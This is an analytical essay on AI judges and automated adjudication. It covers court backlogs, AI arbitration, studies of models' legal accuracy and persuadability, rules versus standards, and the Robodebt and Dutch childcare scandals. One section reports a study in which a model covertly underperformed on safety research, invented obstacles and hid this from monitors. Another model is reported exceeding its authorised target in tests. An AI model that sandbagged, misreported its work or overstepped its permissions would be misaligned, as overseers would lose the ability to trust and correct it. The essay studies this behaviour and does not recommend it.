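The practical case for letting machines decide starts with the people who never reach a judge. Lord Briggs, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, reviewed the civil courts of England and Wales in 2016. In *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026), he recalls finding very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims, because a lawyer costs too much for the sum at stake and the loser may also have to pay the other side's costs. Someone who gives up on an £800 debt for these reasons gains nothing from a human judge's superior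 judgment, because without a machine their claim would not be decided at all.

People who do go to court often wait a long time. India's lower courts have a backlog of 40 million cases, according to a paper that Ferrari and colleagues cite. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that UK employment tribunals had about 70,000 single claims open at the end of June 2026, and that new ones had risen by 28 percent in a year. Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company behind Learned Hand, told the Los Angeles Times that when he was a law clerk, some cases waited almost a year for him because reading the motions would have taken five hours he didn't have.

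Some people may also expect fairer treatment from a machine. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study of judges who use AI, in which Black participants rated the courts as more legitimate and procedurally fair than white and Hispanic participants did. They suggest that communities with a history of mistreatment may see AI as a way to reduce judges' bias.

AI has meanwhile made it much easier to start a case. Briggs points out that a free chatbot can turn a rambling account of a grievance into a passable legal claim within seconds, while court staff and judges need far longer just to read it. He expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people without lawyers.

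So far the evidence that AI is increasing the number of legal claims is thin. Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI* reports that at a law firm's event about AI in September 2026, 40 percent of an audience of mostly in-house lawyers said claimants' use of AI was significantly increasing the number of claims they received. The audience was not a random sample. Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes* reports that Vos has said only that AI may explain a recent rise in county court claims. Employment judges call the evidence that AI affects the complexity of claims anecdotal.

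If claims do surge, courts may find that drafting tools are not enough. Suppose a court receives 100 claims a week and its judges can decide 100. If claims rise by 28 percent, as they did in the employment tribunals, the backlog grows by 28 cases a week, or about 1,450 a year. If a tool lets the judges decide 15 percent more cases, the backlog still grows by 13 a week. Once software does most of the reading and writing, judges spend most of their remaining time checking its work, so the obvious way to save more time is to check less.

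Critics doubt that the savings are real. The article that News Arena India reprinted argues that courts would have to keep auditing and correcting the software, and that people who distrust its decisions would appeal more often. It also warns of a two-tier system in which only some people get a human judge. A welfare benefits dispute that looks routine to a court may still decide whether the claimant can pay the rent.

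Courts may also have simpler problems to fix first. TLT's *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026) summarises a study by the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body. It reports that the court service in England and Wales has spent over £1 billion on digital reform and still handles more than eight million paper forms a year. The Law Society concluded that autonomous AI would make a failing system worse. The judiciary there does not currently let AI decide any case.

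### Why private arbitration may come first

Someone who has been sued did not choose to be in court, and may reasonably demand a human judge. The parties to an arbitration choose their own procedure and the law that applies, so Vos sees little reason to stop them from choosing a machine. He thinks human caution is probably all that holds them back, and that money will probably overcome it.

In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe Arbitrus.ai, a commercial system that two of them built to conduct the entire arbitration. They expect such systems to draw disputes away from public courts one contract at a time. The US Federal Arbitration Act makes this easier by giving private parties wide freedom over how they settle disputes. They tested the system on 100 hypothetical disputes and report no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and only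 two ungrounded sources. These figures measure whether the opinions were complete and properly sourced, not whether the right side won.

They also claim to cut the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, but the saving depends on what the system is compared with. In a footnote, they estimate that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 for a dispute worth less than $75,000, only about twice what their own system would cost. The AAA charges $2,500 for a process that includes a human.

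AI arbitration is also hard to sell because both sides must consent to it. A building firm that owes money may be happy for the case to take another year. Under the AAA's rules, a respondent can decline the AI process even after the claim arrives, and an ordinary arbitration may follow instead.

Companies could avoid this by writing AI arbitration into their contracts before any dispute arises. The AAA expects to eventually extend its system to consumer and employment cases, where such clauses would matter most. A customer who clicks through forty pages of terms, or an employee who badly needs the job, does not agree in the same way as two construction companies with lawyers.

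Courts might also refuse to enforce an award that no human has signed. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that such an award would be legally questionable. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a decision in Canada has already set aside an award because of too much reliance on AI. An award that courts will not enforce has little value, because arbitrators cannot enforce it themselves.

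### How the overseer differs

The loser in an arbitration has some protection because a court has to act before anyone can seize the loser's money. The overseer can enforce its decisions itself. Of the existing systems, it most resembles a platform that suspends accounts, because the platform also controls what it takes away. But unlike a suspended user, an archived resident can't hire a lawyer, talk to a newspaper or move to a competitor.

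A host could try to get consent by writing the overseer's powers into the terms that each resident accepts on arrival. Under the definition of vulnerability that Chomanski borrows, a resident with only one possible host is in no position to refuse those terms. A resident created inside the hosted world never had the chance to read them beforehand.

Most of the systems that decide or propose outcomes today also deal with limited sums. In *Sales*, Hilborne (2026) reports that Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggests experimenting with low-value civil disputes and considers serious criminal cases a very different matter. Archiving is closer to the criminal cases, so eBay's success with refunds is weak evidence that an overseer would make archiving decisions well.

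Whether backlogs could justify an overseer depends on the number of residents. In the world of 1,250 people, archiving 250 of them for their conduct would require 250 hearings. If each took a day, one human judge could hear them all in about a year, and at the AAA's price of $2,500 per case they would cost $625,000. With a million residents and the same share at risk, there would be 200,000 hearings, which would take 800 judges a year and cost $500 million. A host of that size could plausibly say it cannot give everyone a human hearing. But if its only problem is a shortage of computing power, it could slow everyone down or draw lots without holding hearings.

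## Do AI judges apply the law more accurately and consistently than human judges?

A host that cannot afford 200,000 human hearings might reply that its residents lose little without them, because human judges are unreliable. Human judges do disagree with one another. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 US federal judges the same written reports on offenders and asked each judge to sentence them. One extortionist would have got 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine from the harshest judge, and three years with no fine from the most lenient.

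Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on identical cases. In 1974, US law left sentencing almost entirely to the judge. Congress has since introduced guidelines to narrow the range of sentences, but other courts are noisy too. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared immigration judges in Miami and found that one had granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. The two judges heard different people, but immigration courts generally assign cases at random, so one judge is very unlikely to have received nearly all the weak claims.

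### The hungry judges

The best-known evidence against human judges is much weaker. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the share returned to about 65 percent. Many people concluded that parole decisions depend on when the judge last ate.

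That would follow only if the cases came up in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) examined how the hearings worked and found that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before taking a break, and within each group the prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they controlled for legal representation.

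Glöckner (2016) then pointed to another possible cause. Granting a request took about seven minutes and refusing one about five, so a judge who puts off longer cases until after the break will end each session with refusals, even without being hungry. His simulations suggested the original study had overestimated the effect. Hunger may still matter a little, but the case for AI judges doesn't depend on it. The sentencing study is better evidence because every judge read the same files.

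### Sixty-one judges and a car accident

One comparison between human and AI judges reuses an experiment that Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, ran only on humans. They gave 61 US federal judges a realistic but fictitious file about a car accident and 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the damages. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, both parties lived in the other, and the court was in a third state. The choice mattered because one state's law capped the damages.

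Some of the judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, and the others that they sat in South Dakota. Wyoming courts follow a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota courts use a standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is normally the parties' home state if they share one. The correct answer therefore depended on the court as well as on the accident.

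| Where the court sits | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Klerman and Spamann also varied which party deserved more sympathy, creating eight versions of the case, each decided by seven or eight judges. The judges followed the law about 77 percent of the time under the rule and less than 50 percent under the standard. Because there were so few judges, Klerman and Spamann call this at best weak evidence that the law matters, or that rules constrain judges more than standards do. They found no sign that sympathy affected the rulings.

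In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same problem to GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100 percent of runs, under both the rule and the standard, compared with 52 percent for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did. Both companies have since released newer models.

The 52 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the original figures. If about half the judges were given the rule and 77 percent of those followed it, an overall average of 52 percent would mean that only about 27 percent of the rest followed the standard. A gap that wide would be statistically significant even with 61 judges, yet Posner and Saran report that the judges' gap between rule and standard was not significant. The two papers presumably count departures from the law differently, but GPT-5 does better than the judges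 on either count.

A perfect score on this problem is less impressive than a perfect score on 61 different problems. Running one model many times on eight versions of a case shows that its answer is stable, but gives little evidence of how it would decide other cases. The original experiment had also been public for years, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. Federal judges usually have law clerks to research technical points like this one, so working alone on a file for 50 minutes is unusual for them.

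### Were the judges wrong or just flexible?

Posner and Saran define an error as a departure from the law, but add that not every departure is lawless. A judge in the South Dakota version who picked the "wrong" state may have been using discretion that the standard allows. If so, GPT-5's perfect record shows only that it never used that discretion.

This defence covers some of the human judges at most, and not those who departed from Wyoming's rule, which leaves very little room for discretion. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that the judges who had the flexible standard tended to apply the old place-of-accident rule instead. A judge who falls back on a familiar rule that doesn't apply is probably making a mistake rather than exercising discretion.

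Other departures look more deliberate. In Klerman and Spamann's 2021 working paper, many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. They may have thought it unfair for an injured person to lose money because of where a collision happened. The experiment cannot distinguish these judges from those who misread the law, so nobody knows how much of the humans' 48 percent came from misreading it.

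Posner doesn't treat the result as a straightforward win for AI. In an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago's account, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He attributes the result to models learning from published judicial opinions, which give the formal reasons for a decision and leave out much of what moved the judge. The result fits an earlier experiment, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025), in which precedent strongly affected GPT-4o but sympathy did not.

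Other evidence also suggests that current models know settled law well. In Salinas et al. (2026), experts compared answers to contract law questions without knowing whether a model or a professor had written them. The experts flagged 3.53 percent of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.06 percent of the professors'. Explaining the law to a student is easier than deciding a contested case, but these results make it hard to argue that models go wrong because they don't know the law.

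How well AI interprets disputed words is less settled. The University of Chicago's account mentions a federal appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), which criticizes this practice, describes its supporters as believing that models are already good enough for judges to consider trusting their help. Those supporters are defending AI as an assistant, a much more limited role than overseer.

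### Three models sit a Polish exam

A judge also has to work out which legal questions a case raises and write a judgment that answers them. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested this by giving three models the exam that lawyers must pass to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a small Polish model called Bielik. They had the same time limits as human candidates but, unlike the candidates, could search a database of statutes and past rulings.

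On the 50 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 scored 74 percent and Bielik 70 percent. Claude scored 40 percent because it ran out of time after answering 30 questions, 20 of them correctly. The written part required a full judgment on a case, and the pass mark was 50 out of 100. The official examiners gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 30 and Bielik 8.

All three models scored zero for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that do not exist and applied real ones where they were irrelevant. Even so, the examiners at first thought the judgments were legally sound, because they looked and read like real judgments.

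The models could have got most verdicts right despite these marks, because the exam gives far more weight to the reasoning than to the outcome. The examiners found Claude's ruling largely correct, although its reasons were not. The test also covered only one case, with one attempt per model. Either the examiners made a mistake or the paper misreports them, because it says they criticised GPT-4.1 for naming several panel members where the case required one, and Claude for naming one where the case required three. All three models are now old, so their failure is poor evidence about what a model could do in December 2026.

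The models did much better at routine checks. Karp and colleagues also had them extract details from 101 past cases, such as the date of the appeal, the fee paid and whether the appellant had notified the public body. GPT-4.1 was correct about 98 percent of the time. This is encouraging for simple eligibility decisions, but only 4 percent of the appeals in the data had missed their deadline, so a system that marked every appeal as on time would still have been right about the deadline in 96 percent of cases.

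The finding that may matter most for the hosted world comes from having GPT-4o grade the same three judgments. Karp and colleagues gave it the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it awarded 88 points to GPT-4.1, 90 to Claude and 85 to Bielik, so all three would have passed comfortably. Its highest and lowest marks were only five points apart, compared with 29 for the examiners. A host relying on a second AI system to catch the overseer's mistakes would want much better evidence that the second system could recognise them.

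### How far can a good advocate sway a model?

In many appeals, competent judges disagree about the correct answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on 15 such cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. Four models acted as advocates and wrote a total of 1,200 arguments, some much more persuasive than others. Twenty model configurations, including several models at two reasoning settings, then acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and chose a winner.

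A judge has to be open to persuasion, or there would be no point in hearing the parties. But the result should not depend too heavily on who has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis measured this dependence by assigning advocates to sides at random, so that each should win about half the time if the judge decides purely on the merits. For two advocates who meet n times and win m1 and m2 of those cases, persuadability is |m1 − m2| / 2n, which is how far the more successful advocate's win rate lies above one half. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25.

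Every judge model could be persuaded to some extent. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The table gives results for five of the models, with a range where settings or versions of the test differed. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a judge decided a case without hearing any arguments, then read one argument for the other side.

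| Judge model | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result changes when the parties swap order | One-sided argument changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 66–73% | 11% | 7–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68–73% | 14–17% | 17–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–79% | 16–18% | 11–18% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63–67% | 58% | 82% |

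GPT-5-nano could barely tell a strong argument from a weak one, which is the only reason it looks independent in the first column. More than half of its results changed when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides. The larger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did much better in the other two columns. Those larger models are now a year old, and the small models in the study were never any developer's best.

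Part of the effect of swapping the order is probably ordinary variation between runs. When Suttle and Lillis had the models decide the same cases repeatedly with no arguments, GPT-5.1 at its lower reasoning setting gave its usual answer 89 percent of the time. At that rate, between 11 and 20 percent of pairs of runs would differ, so the 14 percent of results that changed when the parties swapped may have had nothing to do with order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher setting does seem to have been sensitive to order. It gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time, which implies that at most 6 percent of pairs would differ, yet swapping the order changed 18 percent of its results.

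Human judges have similar weaknesses. Wills notes that the order of the evidence can influence how legal professionals, including judges, assess criminal cases. Suttle and Lillis did not run their test on human judges, so a brilliant barrister may sway a human just as much. They did ask two law graduates which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. The two agreed on only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

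If AI judges can be persuaded, this could be a serious problem in the hosted world because the host can afford the better advocate. Suppose 100 residents have evenly balanced cases, so each side should win half. If the host's advocate wins 73, as the strongest advocate did before some of the leading models, 23 residents have lost because of the advocate. An overseer could protect residents by giving both sides the same advocate, which costs little when the advocate is software. It could also have every case heard twice, switching which side goes first, and treat different results as a sign that the case is close. Posner would want a person to decide those cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

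Legally irrelevant differences in how an argument is presented can also change a model's ruling. In the test with one-sided arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher setting changed its answer in 11 percent of trials when it saw only the argument, and in 55 percent when the same argument came as a user's reply to Claude's own earlier ruling. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often when the argument came as a reply. A resident who asked Claude to reconsider would therefore have a good chance of success because of sycophancy rather than the argument's merits, while GPT-5.1 would give the resident's argument less weight than it deserved.

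### Consistent with what?

A host can remove most of the inconsistency between judges by using one model for everybody, but each resident's outcome may then depend on which model the host chose. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. On the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.1.

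The models were giving advice, not deciding cases, and lawyers have long disagreed about the question. Each model was more consistent than most groups of people would be, but the two almost always gave opposite advice. When judges disagree on a question like this, the outcome depends on which judge hears the case. A consistent model would instead apply the same policy in every case, though nobody voted for it. That policy is at least easier to discover than the habits of 61 judges, since anyone with access to the model can ask it the same question a thousand times before it decides a real case.

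That kind of testing is useful only while the model stays the same. Google withdrew the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could finish their experiments, so they switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro and reran the original prompts to keep the comparison fair. A host that updates its overseer in June cannot easily rerun the cases of residents it archived in May. If the new version would have spared some of them, those residents lost running time because of when the update happened. The host could avoid this by keeping the old version, but it would also keep that version's mistakes.

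### A model that quietly did worse work

Newer models may not apply the law as faithfully as GPT-5 did. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with research on AI safety. They gave it matched coding tasks, described in some cases as safety research and in others as research on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the first description and about 16 percent under the second, and it did not tell anyone that it was doing less.

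An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such gap. OpenAI links the drop to GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

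None of these tasks involved judging, and doing less of a coding task is different from misapplying a law. The finding is still somewhat relevant to judging, because an order to archive people who missed a working-hours target could easily raise ethical doubts. A human judge who objects to a law can say so in the judgment, or resign. An overseer that behaved like GPT-6 Astra might instead find imaginary problems with the evidence in some cases and spare those residents. Others with identical records might still be archived, and the written reasons would not explain the difference.

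GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authority, but worse at doing honest work on tasks it had doubts about. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A host would have to test each new version for both honesty and staying within its authority, using the kinds of cases the overseer will decide.

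### Who establishes the facts?

In nearly all of these experiments, the judges did not have to find the facts themselves. The car-accident file stated where the collision happened and where the parties lived. Suttle and Lillis gave their judges a summary with three paragraphs of facts. In a real trial, the parties might dispute any of those facts, and the judge would have to decide which witness to believe. The experiments show that the best models can apply settled law to stated facts very accurately, perhaps more accurately than most judges. They did not test whether a model can tell that a witness is lying or notice that a document is missing.

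The Polish exam shows how easily a system can skip this part of the work. Where the case description did not mention a formal requirement, the software assumed that the appellant had met it. Where the description showed that something was missing, the software normally wrote in the judgment that the appellant had since supplied it, properly and on time. Karp and colleagues had sensible reasons for this in an exam, where nobody can ask the parties for more documents, but a court that did the same would be making up evidence.

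An overseer would have some advantages over any human court. A hosted world can record almost everything, so there may be little dispute about whether a resident worked 98 hours or 100. But the host keeps those records, and it benefits if the resident is archived. If the resident claims that a server failure cost them two hours and the log shows no failure, the overseer has to decide whether to trust the log. GPT-5's perfect score on the choice-of-law problem does not measure how well it would make that decision.

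## What goes wrong when rules are applied without exceptions?

Even if the host's log is accurate and the overseer reads the working-hours rule correctly, the overseer will still archive the resident who worked 98 hours because the servers failed. Better evidence and legal knowledge would not prevent this, because the rule covers someone whom the people who wrote it would have spared.

Aristotle gave the classic explanation in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws are general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case, so lawmakers settle for what is right in most cases. He attributed the resulting errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the lawmakers. His remedy was equity, which means correcting a general rule when it gives an unjust result in a particular case. A judge should decide as the lawmakers would have if they had known about that case.

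Sometimes people cannot tell whether a rule applies at all. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but people could argue about an electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty open texture. He thought lawmakers could never remove it entirely, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in situations they never imagined.

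A numerical threshold leaves Hart's problem in place, because it settles whether a number has been reached but someone still has to choose what to count. If a host's software counts only messages and movement as activity, it will classify a resident who spends three months working on a proof in their head as inactive. The word "active" is as vague as "vehicle", and a programmer has settled its meaning in advance, perhaps without noticing.

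In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer treated rules as generalisations that people follow even where the generalisation is false. A restaurant might ban dogs so that nobody disturbs its customers. The ban covers too much, because it keeps out quiet dogs, and too little, because it lets in noisy people. If the staff admitted every quiet dog, the ban would no longer be a rule, because they would be judging each dog by whether it disturbed customers.

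Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the work that rules and standards require. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on excessive speed is a standard. The rule takes more work to write, because someone has to determine the right number beforehand. The standard takes more work to use, because each driver has to guess what a court will call excessive and each court has to decide afresh. Rules therefore take less work overall for situations that come up often and are much alike. Kaplow also pointed out that lawmakers can refine a rule by adding as many exceptions as they are willing to work out. Archiving decisions in a crowded world would come up often, but the cases would not be much alike, because residents go quiet for very different reasons.

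### A 90-day rule

Suppose the host with 1,000 units of computing power and 1,250 residents tells its overseer to archive anyone who has been inactive for 90 days. The rule is meant to free places that residents have abandoned, for instance by moving to another host for good while the old one keeps a unit reserved for them. The overseer finds 250 inactive residents, which is exactly how many units the host is short. Of these, 200 have abandoned their places, and the other 50 are mourning, meditating or ill. Another 40 residents have left for good but don't count as inactive, because each left behind a script that sends a message every week.

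| | Inactive for 90 days | Active, according to the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned their place | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Still live there | 50 | 960 | 1,010 |
| Total | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 |

The rule gives the right result for 1,160 of the 1,250 residents, so the host could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 93 percent. But one in five of the people the overseer archives were still living there. They lose their running time, while the host keeps 40 places open for people who have gone.

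With perfect information, the host would have closed all 240 abandoned places and run the remaining 1,010 residents at 99 percent of full speed. Even without discovering the scripts, it could have spared the 50 and run everyone at about 95 percent.

Raising the limit to 180 days would save some of the 50 and leave more abandoned places open. It would not catch any of the scripts, which can keep running past any limit. Once residents know the rule, more of those who leave will probably set up a script. People who suddenly fall ill or lose someone are the least likely to have one ready.

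### The case for rigidity

Ninety mistakes may still be fewer than a judge would make without the rule. Suppose the host drops the 90-day limit and tells the overseer to consider all the evidence and archive whoever has really left. If the overseer is wrong about one resident in ten, it archives 101 people who still lived there, twice as many as before. Schauer defends rules partly for this reason. People who look past a rule to its purpose often misjudge the purpose or the facts, so an imperfect rule can still do better than judges who try to get each case right.

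A strict rule also treats popular and unpopular residents alike. If administrators can make exceptions, outsiders can't easily tell an exception made for a friend from one made for a good reason. In Miles's story, the administrators used this freedom to archive a critic. Under the 90-day rule, any resident who sends one message every three months is safe, including a critic, and doesn't have to explain to the host how they spend their time.

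Kieffaber (2025), who also co-wrote the article about Arbitrus.ai, takes this argument to its extreme in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*. Kieffaber imagines a new democratic republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Before acting, citizens can type in their plan and get a ruling on whether it is legal, with reasons. If they go ahead and the state prosecutes, the ruling is the same. The country has no case law and no lawyers. Kieffaber asks readers to assume that all this works, and argues that textualists, who want judges to apply only the words of a statute, have to call it a utopia.

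The argument depends on the view that power is frightening when it is unpredictable. Warlords and states both kill people, but a state under law kills only in circumstances that citizens can know in advance. A selfish despot may be loosely predictable but can change course at any moment, while a written text stays the same. Kieffaber writes that "we would rather be certain than good", since people have never agreed on what is good.

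This would be valuable to a digital resident planning a hundred days of silent meditation, who could ask the overseer beforehand and learn that a single message on day 80 would keep them running. But asking in advance only helps people who can plan. A resident who has been too ill to do anything for 90 days can only find out why the overseer is about to archive them. Kieffaber also accepts that a law can be both predictable and oppressive, like the bondage of a slave who knows exactly where its limits are.

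One of Kieffaber's own examples counts against using Judge.AI. Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court justice whom textualists most admire, said that a judge in Nazi Germany with orders to send Jews and Poles to their deaths would have to resign. Kieffaber infers that a textualist judge's work is amoral and therefore suitable for a machine. But a government that needs human judges risks losing some of them when its laws become monstrous. This protection is weaker than it sounds, since very few German judges resigned, but Judge.AI would remove it altogether.

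### When the rule states the purpose

A host might try to avoid a rule that covers too much or too little by making its purpose the rule. For example, it could tell the overseer to distribute computing power in whatever way produces the most total welfare. The rule and its purpose would then be the same, and equity would apparently have nothing to correct.

Under such a rule, the minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe as having superhumanly strong claims could take nearly everything. One kind, the super-beneficiary, is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The term is a politer name for the "utility monster" that the philosopher Robert Nozick invented as an objection to utilitarianism. In humans, hunger and boredom evolved to limit most pleasures, but a designer of digital minds could leave out those limits.

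The size of minds might matter too. Shulman and Bostrom reason that if welfare grows faster than the computing power required as minds get larger, "a few giant minds" would produce the greatest total welfare, and if it grows more slowly, enormous numbers of tiny minds would. Minds of roughly human size would be the best use of computing power only by coincidence, so ordinary residents should expect to lose out in either case.

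Suppose five of the 1,250 residents are super-beneficiaries who gain 100 points of welfare from every unit of computing power, no matter how much they already have, while everybody else gains one point per unit. If each resident gets an equal share of 0.8 units, the total is 1,396 points. If the five get all 1,000 units, the total is 100,000. An overseer that exactly follows a rule to maximize total welfare will therefore archive the other 1,245 residents.

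Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent, rather than giving super-beneficiaries everything. Someone who cares only about total welfare would find the compromise almost as good. Humans could still do very well, because digital minds might make the world astronomically richer.

The compromise does not work in a crowded world without that wealth. There, 0.01 percent of the computing power is a tenth of a unit, which would give each of the other 1,245 residents about 42 minutes of experience a year. They would need a guaranteed minimum per person instead of a percentage. Running each of them at half speed would use 622.5 units and leave 377.5 for the five. Total welfare would be about 38,000 points, far below the maximum but 27 times what equal shares produce.

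Aristotle's test is harder to apply to the welfare rule than to the 90-day rule. A judge who asks what the writers of the 90-day rule wanted can see that they did not mean to target people in mourning. But the welfare rule already states exactly what its writers wanted, so to correct it, a judge would need to know what else they cared about and forgot to mention.

### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia introduced an automated scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. It applied a crude rule to hundreds of thousands of people. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while employers reported a total for a longer period. If the software found a difference that the recipient did not explain, it divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights.

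Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. They truthfully report no income, but the software averages the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 each time they claimed. If a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software would cut it by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and produce a debt of A$5,850 for someone who owes nothing.

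A person who earned the same A$26,000 while claiming the benefit and hid all of it owes A$6,500, but averaging produces the same A$5,850 bill. Like the 90-day rule, averaging penalizes honest people with irregular lives and is slightly too lenient with some of the people it was meant to catch.

A royal commission, quoted in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, found that officials had earlier used averaging "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and alongside other information. The scheme instead based its decisions on this rough estimate alone. Its designers planned to apply averaging to more than 850,000 cases and collect over A$1 billion.

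An early critic of Australia's Robodebt scheme, who wrote about its method in 2017, recalls on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that he thought at the time the welfare agency "couldn't possibly have done that". Two years later, a welfare recipient, Deanna Amato, brought a test case, and the government admitted that the scheme was unlawful. It had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by a later government. Repayments and compensation totalled A$2.4 billion, including a settlement that needed court approval, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The Royal Commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

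Robodebt broke the rules it was meant to apply, though it is often used as an example of software following rules too strictly. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme did not comply with the parts of the Social Security Act on calculating income. Anyone applying the Act strictly would have cancelled the debts. The software applied a rule that Parliament had not passed, so a host that wants to avoid the same failure has to check the overseer's code against the published rules, as well as checking its decisions against the code.

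### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials and judges enforced a harsh reading of a law that parliament had passed. The state paid childcare allowance in advance, based on what parents expected to spend, and checked the claims later, sometimes after five years. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves and prove it. Under what people called the "all or nothing" approach, if parents could not prove that they had paid the full cost, the tax office treated them as entitled to nothing for that year and demanded the entire allowance back.

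*Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes a parent whose childcare cost €11,891 in 2013 but who could show payments of only €11,775.56. Because of the €115.44 gap, less than 1 percent of the cost, the tax office set the parent's allowance for the whole year at zero. In April 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, overturned that decision, but only because the gap was too small to count as a failure to pay.

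According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by a European advisory body on constitutional law, some parents had to return about €30,000 a year for several years, although only a much smaller part of that was incorrect. The tax office refused a personal repayment plan to anyone it suspected of malice or gross negligence, and could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. It put 25,000 to 35,000 people in that category between 2012 and 2019, without justification in 94 percent of cases.

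The tax office did have an argument for being so severe. Suppose a parent who is entitled to €10,000 can get an extra €1,000 by overstating the costs, and officials check one claim in ten. On average, a dishonest parent gains €900 if officials take back only the extra €1,000, but loses €100 if they take back the full €11,000. But a separate fine for deliberate overstatement would also have deterred dishonest parents, without ruining those who had lost a receipt.

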